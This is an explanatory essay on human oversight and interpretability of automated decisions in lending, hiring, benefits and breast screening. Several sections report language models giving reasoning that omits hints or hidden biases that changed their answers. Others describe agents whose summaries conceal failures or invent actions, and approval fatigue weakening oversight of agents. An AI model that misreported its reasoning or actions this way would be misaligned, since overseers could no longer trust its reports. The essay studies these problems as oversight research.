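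*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2024 study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. The exception in that title is the same problem Bansal and colleagues found with sensible arguments for wrong answers to logic questions. A language model can produce such arguments for every file without anyone at the lender having to write them.

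Researchers have begun to vary the wording of explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment with neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of a language model's predictions. The researchers expected people to follow the predictions more often as the explanations became more persuasive. They also measured accuracy and whether people's confidence matched it, because following more predictions helps only if those predictions are correct. The most persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of persuasiveness from the effect of that language.

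*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares two types of explanation in a fact-checking task. One type connects the evidence to the model's verdict that a claim is true or false, and the other connects it to the model's uncertainty. The second type combines an explanation of one output with information about reliability. At the lender, it might show an officer that the software's uncertainty comes from two records that give different debts, so she would check the documents that could settle the question.

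This newer work gives little reason to abandon the earlier conclusion that explanations can increase trust without helping people find errors. Language models do make verification more practical in one respect, because they can point to a passage as easily as they can compose an argument. Suppose a model reads an applicant's letter and wrongly reports a missed payment. A polished paragraph about financial discipline would do little to help the officer, but if the model shows her the sentence it relied on, "I have never missed a payment", she can see the mistake immediately.

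## Decisions made by language models and AI agents

A language model that reads an applicant's letter supplies only one input to the scorecard. If the lender instead gave the model the whole file and let it decide, nobody would have a formula to check.

### Screening a job application

Suppose the lender is hiring a loan officer. It might use a scorecard that gives two points for each year of experience and ten for a banking qualification, and interview anyone who reaches 20. A candidate can see from the scorecard that her name and hobbies do not count. If the lender uses a language model instead, it supplies the job description, her CV and a paragraph of instructions, and the model outputs "interview" or "reject" with a few sentences of reasons.

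Even when a language model's instructions mention only experience and qualifications, any word in the CV can affect its output, and nobody can look up how much each word counted. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage proposal, would adapt a method that economists use to study human recruiters. The model would take the recruiter's place, and researchers would estimate which parts of a profile it emphasises or overlooks. In lending, this method would at best give the lender estimates of weights that it could have read from a scorecard.

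A language model's output can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the job, whereas the scorecard gives a candidate the same points however she words her CV. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models for matching CVs to job adverts could be as sensitive to other small changes in a CV as to changes in the candidate's demographic details. They suggest that some unfairness may come from the models' general sensitivity to small changes.

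A language model can write fluent reasons for opposite decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes two loan applications given to Claude Sonnet 4 that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one, calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason, so a loan officer who read only one would have seen a sensible argument about debt.

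Lawyers writing on Mondaq point out that a company can still explain which data it used, which version of the model it ran, how it validated the model and where people can review the results. A rejected loan applicant would learn from this how the lender runs its system, but not why the system rejected her.

### Stated reasons, written reasoning and internal computation

The most obvious place to look for an explanation is the reasons the model generates, either with the decision or later on request. These are post-hoc explanations in ordinary prose, and the Dutch regulator's doubts about asking a model to explain itself apply to them.

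Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. This text becomes part of the model's input for the answer, so it can influence the decision, unlike reasons written afterwards. But the model may also use information that never appears in the text.

Researchers can also study the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes the application. This sometimes shows that what a model writes differs from what it computes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which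 is a correct way to add but leaves out the lookup.

Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. By that standard, an explanation of why a candidate was rejected could omit thousands of minor calculations, but it would have to include her name as a factor if it made a difference.

### Tests with planted hints

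To test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, researchers often add a hint that should be irrelevant to the question. They then check whether the hint changes the model's answer and whether the reasoning mentions it.

In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice options rearranged so that the correct answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

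In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, acknowledge hints that change their answers. A hint might state that "the answer is C". *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a reviewer should not take length as a sign of openness.

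Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that exploited sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, only 53.9% of the time. A manager who adds "I really liked this candidate" to the lender's instructions could unintentionally plant such a hint.

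Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. This is a crude measure, because a text can mention a hint without giving it as a reason. Still, a lender that stores only the final answer, or sends only that to the candidate, may leave out the more informative text.

How often a model acknowledges hints depends heavily on the test. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39%, while Chua and Evans, using different prompts, found 59%. A third team found that the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rate also depends on the counting method. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, their rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

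*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses experiments on small and medium-sized models to raise a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that searching for particular words can mislead. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem. The objection matters less when the candidate could challenge the omitted factor. If a manager's note or the candidate's race changed the result, reasoning that leaves it out is no use to her, however accurate the rest is.

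A model's written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems. Some researchers argue that a model needs the written steps to solve these, so the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues take this argument seriously and suggest judging faithfulness task by task. The reasoning is probably less reliable for CV screening, because a model can decide without working through many steps and almost any CV contains material for a plausible justification.

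Many developers rely on written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% made claims that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Such claims appeared in 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI and 3 of the 13 on law and finance.

### Bias under realistic hiring instructions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide which job candidates to interview. They used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the names to suggest that a candidate was Black or white, male or female. Every set of instructions included one of four versions of a warning against discrimination.

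When the instructions were simple, the warnings worked, and interview rates hardly differed between groups. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's culture description did not eliminate the bias.

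Small changes to the instructions had large effects. With Meta's details, three commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when the models had to write their reasoning first, but returned when the instructions also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. An employer could test its instructions, find no bias, and later introduce bias by adding a sentence about how selective it is.

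A recruiter reading the models' written reasoning would have seen none of this, only ordinary professional reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had another language model review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model with longer reasoning, changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Race and gender never appeared as factors in its reasoning either.

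Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models' internal computations. At each stage of processing, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a vector v. The researchers averaged the vectors for texts that signalled Black and white people, and used the difference between the averages, after rescaling it to length 1, as a direction u associated with race. They then replaced each vector with

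v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u measures how far the vector v points in the race direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 2 and the other 4, b is 3. A value of 3.8 then drops by 0.8 and a value of 2.1 rises by 0.9, so both become 3. The researchers did the same for gender.

In the four edited open models, the gap usually fell below one percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also reduced a bias that deleting names would not have prevented. The models had favoured candidates whose CVs listed an alumni group at Morehouse College, where most students are Black, over those whose CVs listed one at a mainly white university. On a broad knowledge test, the edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points lower than before.

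To make this edit, an employer needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually lack. The employer also has to know which attribute to neutralise, because the edit would not remove a preference that nobody had thought to look for. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and did not use detailed job descriptions.

Arcuschin and colleagues automate that search. In their method, a language model suggests attributes that might matter. Software then produces versions of each application with more or less of an attribute and compares the decisions. If an attribute shifts decisions systematically but is cited in the reasoning for no more than 30% of the decisions that change, they call it an unverbalised bias. Across seven models and three tasks, they found effects of gender and race as well as less expected ones, such as Spanish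 fluency and formal writing. They use "bias" only to mean a systematic shift, and an effect of Spanish fluency may be reasonable if the job requires Spanish. Their evidence is uneven, since about a third of the detected effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero.

### What researchers can establish about one candidate

A bias across many applications does not explain why one person was rejected. In the loan test with religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications, or about 93 more approvals. Suppose 147 decisions changed in their favour and 54 changed against them. The imbalance would show that religion mattered overall, but an applicant whose decision changed could not tell whether religion caused the change or whether any added sentence might have had the same effect.

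The lender could rerun her application many times with different wording, with and without the detail she suspects. If the result consistently depends on that detail, she has good evidence about her own case without anyone needing access to the model's internals. Like a counterfactual for the 400-input model, the test covers only the details that someone chooses to check.

Internal methods can test a suspected cause more directly. Researchers can alter or replace selected activations and see whether the output changes. If neutralising the race direction changed one candidate's rejection to an interview, that would be evidence that the information in that direction affected her result. If she was still rejected, race might still have played a part, because some models can reach the same answer by several internal routes. Barez and colleagues describe models in which another route takes over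 when researchers block one.

Their review, published in November 2026, lists further obstacles. An intervention can change the meaning of the text in ways the researchers did not intend. The most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models, while methods that need less computation may show only that information is present in the activations, not that the model used it. Most methods also examine one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, although an argument about a candidate spans whole sentences.

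Researchers can therefore sometimes confirm that a particular factor influenced a large model's decision, but they cannot yet get a complete and reliable list of the factors that did. A rejected candidate can rule out an effect of her name by reading the scorecard's formula, but she cannot do the same with a large model.

One response is to build language models that are easier to understand from the start, as Rudin recommends for other high-stakes systems. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gao and colleagues, who trained models with most of their internal connections set to zero, which made it easier to find the few connections responsible for a behaviour. But such a model would have to be much larger to match an ordinary one, which is currently impractical for the language models companies use.

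### Twenty approvals for one loan

A model that screens CVs produces one output for a person to review. An AI agent built on the same model takes many linked actions. Suppose the lender uses an agent that takes 20 actions for each loan application, such as opening the file, requesting a credit report, copying the debt figure, calculating the score and sending the letter. If the five officers had to approve every action on 500 applications a day, they would get 10,000 requests. Each officer would get 2,000, or about one every 14 seconds.

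Checking each action separately can also miss a mistake that carries over from one action to the next. If the agent copies an outdated debt of €5,000 in its fourth action, the 16 actions that follow may all be correct given that figure. An officer asked to approve the calculation would see correct arithmetic. If each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 18% of applications will still contain at least one mistake after 20 actions.

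*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents demand more attention than people can give. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging each step, remembering the agent's plan and anticipating the consequences, and the agent produces text faster than they can read it. Repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper also warns that people who delegate a task may gradually lose the skill to check it. It is a position paper that draws on other research, so it does not measure how quickly this happens.

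Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests from the company's software-writing agent. This figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, users who reject three in a hundred could be catching every dangerous one.

Anthropic tested how carefully people check these requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

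The company published these results to justify letting the automatic check replace most requests for approval, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. The study also reports how often the check stopped dangerous commands (h, in the terms used for reviewers) but not how often it stopped harmless ones (f).

The result may not transfer to decisions about people either. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. A loan agent that copies an outdated debt figure does none of these things. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems.

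### Consequential steps, limits and action records

If people can't check every action, the lender could ask them to approve only the consequential ones. The agent might read files and calculate scores freely, but need an officer's approval to send a refusal. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that they engage more when they have something substantial to judge. They may not be catching more errors, however, since people may reject a safe plan because they want something else. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that software developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

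An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the automatic check handle approvals for all the code he writes, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he examines each review himself. The lender would find it harder to divide the work this way, because the consequential step may look trivial. Sending the letter affects the applicant, but the agent made the mistake earlier, when it copied her debt. An officer who approves the letter needs to see the debt figure and its source, not just the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues suggest presenting a finished unit of work all at once for this kind of review, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together.

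Anticipatory oversight sets limits in advance, so it does not depend on anyone staying attentive throughout the day. The lender could stop the agent from looking at social media or using a credit report more than 30 days old. Software can enforce those rules as strictly on the 500th application as on the first. Baum and Laux describe this as asking whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, instead of whether one decision was acceptable.

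Such limits take work to maintain, and people tend to loosen them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes confining an agent to an isolated environment as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Limits also don't prevent bad decisions within the permitted range. The rule on old credit reports, for example, would not help if a new report contained the wrong debt.

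A record of the agent's actions can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. A manager might notice that the agent opened the bank statement in only half of the files, or that it took the debt figure from the same faulty source in 300 of them. Like the Friday audit, reviewing this record comes too late for an applicant whose refusal has already gone out, unless the lender can reopen her case. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's summary with the raw log, because such summaries sometimes conceal failures or describe actions the agent did not take.

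Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor approvals could make later agents harder to oversee, though they have not demonstrated this. If a developer treats approval as a sign of success and trains the next version on it, the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that tired people approve quickly. Planted errors would help here too, since they show a developer which approvals came from people who were still checking.

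With the raw log, a refused applicant does not have to rely on the model's written account of why it refused her. If the log shows that the agent opened a credit report from March and copied a debt of €5,000 from it, she can point to her later repayment of €3,000.

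## Requiring oversight, interpretability or both

Under the permissive reading of "supervised or interpretable", either property is enough. On that reading, if the invented lender already pays officers to review its decisions, replacing its opaque model as well may seem redundant. A lender with a published scorecard could likewise question why it still needs officers.

### The argument that either is enough

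The argument has three premises:

- Both demands exist to prevent wrong decisions.
- A competent reviewer can judge a case without understanding the model.
- Experts can check an interpretable rule once, before anyone uses it.

If all three are true, the argument goes, a system that meets one demand does not need to meet the other.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two safeguards may prevent different mistakes. An officer who reads payslips and telephones applicants can correct an opaque model, and an analyst who reads the scorecard can find a badly chosen weight before it affects anybody. But suppose 300 of the lender's 500 monthly errors come from the harsh weight on debt and 200 from outdated figures in applicants' files. Correcting the weight in advance would prevent only the 300. Officers who compare every figure with a bank statement could prevent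 the 200, but they would probably miss most of the 300, because the figures in those cases are correct.

A more cautious version of the argument is that one safeguard is enough when it prevents the errors that matter most. Whether it prevents them depends on the argument's premises, and two government benefits scandals show how the second and third premises can be false.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

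Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the Dutch tax authorities used to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal.

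One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that this input gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores.

An official who sees only a high score cannot tell that nationality raised it. She could check the claim perfectly and still miss the discrimination, because it affects which claims reach her. For example, a benefits office might receive 8,000 claims from citizens and 2,000 from non-citizens, with mistakes in 5% of the claims from each group. If a model flagged 1,000 claims from each group, officials who made no errors would find 50 mistakes in each and accuse nobody wrongly. But a non-citizen would have a one in two chance of being investigated, compared with one in eight for a citizen. The office would also catch half of the non-citizens' mistakes but only an eighth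 of the citizens'.

The second premise can therefore be true of every case an official reviews but false of the system as a whole. In the real scandal it was false of the individual cases too, since whatever checks the authorities made did not stop the false accusations.

An explanation attached to each flag could have shown officials that nationality contributed to it, though they would still have needed to see this as a problem and have someone to report it to. Outsiders could have found the problem from a list of the model's inputs. They could also have found it without understanding the model, by comparing how often it flagged citizens and non-citizens. The scandal is strong evidence against relying only on case-by-case review, but weaker evidence that the system had to be interpretable, because a statistical audit might have been enough.

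### Robodebt's averaging rule

Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, used a rule that was easy to understand. It divided a person's annual income by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight.

This works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But suppose a seasonal worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the rule makes it look as if she hid A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

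Amnesty International's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* describes the result as erroneous debts issued indiscriminately to people who were already vulnerable and disadvantaged.

Robodebt's rule used one division and one comparison, which made it about as interpretable as a model can be. Anyone who tried it on a seasonal worker's payslips would have found the fault in minutes. Interpretability makes a fault easier to find, but someone still has to look for it and have the power to stop the system, and Robodebt's managers wanted a high volume of notices.

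Defenders of the third premise can fairly reply that Robodebt was never properly checked, so it does not show that checking fails. But this reply changes their requirement to a form of anticipatory oversight, in which a deployer must show that a competent person examined the rule and could have rejected it.

Checking a rule once may not be enough either. Suppose prices, wages and debts all rise by 16% over several years. An applicant in the same position as the one with 53 points would now earn €34,800 and owe €5,800, which gives her 69.6 − 17.4 + 8 = 60.2 points. The lender would accept her under the same formula that the experts had approved, although she is no better able to repay than the woman it refused.

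### London's case for testing

A good test could have exposed both faults without anyone reading the systems' code. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that such tests matter more than explanations in medicine.

He begins by noting that doctors often know little about why treatments work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Convincing but false explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent a recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

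Doctors' judgement is also often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an older patient with several illnesses may be unable to say exactly why. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to make predictions and undervalue statistical methods. On this view, it would be odd to reject an accurate model for being opaque when doctors' judgement often is too.

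London proposes that regulators limit each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Researchers would compare each system with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards. If a simpler model is less accurate, some patients will go undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients get some other benefit.

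A well-known counterexample is a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were less likely to die, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the danger lay in using it to decide who needs care. He would restrict the network to predicting who dies under current care.

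However, somebody has to notice that the questions differ, which is easier when a model visibly subtracts risk for asthma. London's reply shows that interpretability is not the only protection, but not that testing would have revealed the mismatch in time.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for London's position comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI.

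The software was a convolutional neural network, an opaque type of model used for images. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to one radiologist.

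Detecting more cancers would be less reassuring if the new arrangement missed others. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

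| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the two groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported this as a 12% reduction, but the interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis,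 which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, but the simulated system in one of those experiments was wrong 30% of the time. MASAI measured outcomes for real patients when radiologists used a much better system, and those outcomes include the effects of any wrong suggestions that misled the radiologists.

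MASAI supports using an opaque model with human oversight, since a radiologist still read every scan. It did not test whether explanations would have improved the results, or whether an interpretable model would have done as well.

Some evidence also supports removing the reviewer. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial published in 2023, AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which the researchers judged non-inferior. In a 2018 trial of 900 people with diabetes, a deep-learning system looked for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, meeting the targets agreed with the US regulator.

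Health services have so far been more cautious. In November 2026 NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial will test whether most scans need only one specialist instead of two, but a specialist will still see every scan.

Some philosophers reply to London that a patient benefits from a prediction only if her doctor interprets it well and she accepts the advice, so a less accurate model that both can understand might lead to better health. This is possible, but the experiments on explanations give little reason to expect it in general. A trial like MASAI could settle the question for a particular system, because it measures what the doctors and the software achieve together.

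London's argument is harder to apply to lending. Screening programmes can follow the women they clear and count the cancers that appear later, but a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To test its refusals, it would have to lend to a random sample of low-scoring applicants and accept the losses.

### Binns on individual justice

Reuben Binns (2022) gives a reason to keep a person involved even if a tested model made fewer mistakes than any officer. His argument rests on individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should judge each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. As Green summarises the argument, individual justice requires human judgement in decisions that involve ethical and contextual analysis.

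The refused applicant lost 12 points relative to the average applicant because she had been in her job for only two years. Suppose she had left a previous job of ten years to care for her dying mother. The scorecard has no term for this. The lender could add one for carers, but the next applicant might have taken time off to recover from an accident. However many terms the lender adds, the formula will give the same score to everyone with the same entries, even if their circumstances differ in ways that nobody recorded.

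The applicant objects to the lender generalising about her at all, so even a perfect explanation of how it did so would not help her. This is a problem for the first premise of the argument that either oversight or interpretability is enough, because human judgement has a purpose that an interpretable model cannot serve.

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives a similar example. A teacher talks to a student who keeps doing badly and learns that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings. She can then extend his deadlines or assess him differently, whereas a system that applied fixed standards would penalise him. The paper links this kind of oversight to empathy and treats it as separate from correcting errors and from having someone to hold accountable.

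Some legal scholars go further and consider human control necessary regardless of what it achieves. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, notes that these scholars connect human control with democratic legitimacy but rarely explain the connection at length. She thinks the EU's policy focus on human control is misguided because people oversee automation poorly.

Discretion can also produce injustice, because an officer who is free to help the carer in light of her circumstances is also free to treat two carers differently. The officer may sympathise more readily with applicants who resemble her or who tell their story well. Green cites several studies in which judges overrode risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways.

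Binns's argument justifies human review only when a decision calls for judgement about someone's circumstances, which is hardly true of reading a mammogram. The reviewer must also see facts that the model did not use and be allowed to depart from its output.

### What the safeguards cost

Reviewing 10,000 applications a month at ten minutes each takes about 1,667 hours. An officer who works eight hours a day for twenty days has 160 hours, so the lender would need ten or eleven officers instead of five. If it kept five and still required ten minutes per application, they would review 240 of the 500 applications that arrive each day. After twenty working days, 5,200 applicants would be waiting, and the last of them would not get a decision for more than four weeks. Someone who needs a loan to repair the car she drives to work may be no better off with a correct decision in a month than with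 a wrong one today.

Medicine has the same problem. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes screening programmes that are short of radiologists, who interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. A country that requires two readers for every scan may have to screen fewer women or screen them later.

Review also makes decisions less consistent. If one loan officer accepts a third of borderline applicants and another accepts two thirds, a borderline applicant is twice as likely to get a loan from the second officer. Review can lower accuracy too, if reviewers overturn more correct decisions than incorrect ones.

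People who routinely use AI may lose the skills they need to oversee it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When they worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they began using it. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI use was the cause, doctors whom a hospital relies on to check the AI's results would become worse at that task.

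An interpretable model has drawbacks too. It may be slightly less accurate than an opaque one, and the lender's staff may have to spend time guarding against applicants who game it. For example, the applicant with 53 points could reach 61 by claiming four years in her job instead of two, unless somebody checked with her employer.

The lender pays most of the cost of an interpretable model once, during development, but pays for human review with every application. The interpretable model therefore becomes more attractive as the lender makes more decisions, unless the model's extra errors also become expensive.

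### Elish's moral crumple zone

A reviewer who prevents no errors can still be useful to a deployer, because she can take the blame for them. Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in 2019, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people responsible for it.

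Green describes a case from Detroit, made public in 2020, in which police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced an incorrect match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

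Green accepts that the investigators had some control, since they could have been more thorough. But they had not chosen the system, which was almost always wrong, and disciplining them left it in place for the next investigation.

The loan officer with five minutes per file is a clearer example. If she approves the refusal based on a debt of €5,000, the lender can point to her name on the decision. But the lender set her workload, chose what appeared on her screen and decided whether she could see the bank statement. A record of those conditions would make it harder for the lender to present the mistake as hers alone.

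One reason for having a human overseer is that somebody should answer for a decision. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot be liable, since it cannot compensate a victim and the threat of consequences does not deter it. This is a good reason for making a person responsible, but not for choosing the officer, since a manager who selected the model and set the workload had much more control over the result.

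*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises companies for advertising a "human in the loop" to suggest safety. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language that presents a system in the best possible light and obscures what its human reviewers do. The paper advises anyone who encounters the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence there is for it.

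### Green's proposal to prove that oversight works

Green wants to make government agencies answer that question before they use an algorithm. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found none that required agencies to test beforehand whether people could work with the algorithm as intended. He argues that such policies fail to protect people and also make it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it should have rejected, because they give the impression that a human will catch the errors.

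Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard, and upheld Loomis's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may never do that.

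He proposes a two-stage procedure. An agency would first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous tests and on public access to the code, the training data and the development process.

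- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of the decisions, and too much human involvement may make them worse.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the two mixed cases, people should decide without it unless rigorous research shows that it helps them.

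An agency that wanted people and an algorithm to work together would have to test them together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. After deployment, it would monitor how the professionals used it, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

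Green's proposal sensibly puts the burden of proof on agencies, but nobody demands similar proof from officials who decide without an algorithm, even though Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If an agency spends years proving that its reviewers help, people may also suffer from worse decisions in the meantime. Green could answer that a bad algorithm repeats its mistake in every case, not just in those that one official handles.

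It may also be impossible to prove that oversight improves decisions, especially where judgement matters most. Researchers can count missed cancers, but they have no agreed way to determine whether a criminal sentence was just or whether the carer deserved her loan. Laboratory tests may mislead too, since the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County knew things about families that an experiment would not have included.

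Public approval offers limited protection to unpopular minorities. Voters angry about benefit fraud might have approved the Dutch model, at least until they learned how it treated innocent families. Green's list of forbidden uses would have helped only if it had already included nationality-based profiling.

Green argues that even perfect reviewers would not make every system acceptable. If a surveillance system is unjust, he says, accurate oversight only makes it harder to oppose. An agency could meet a requirement to test oversight without showing that it should have the system at all.

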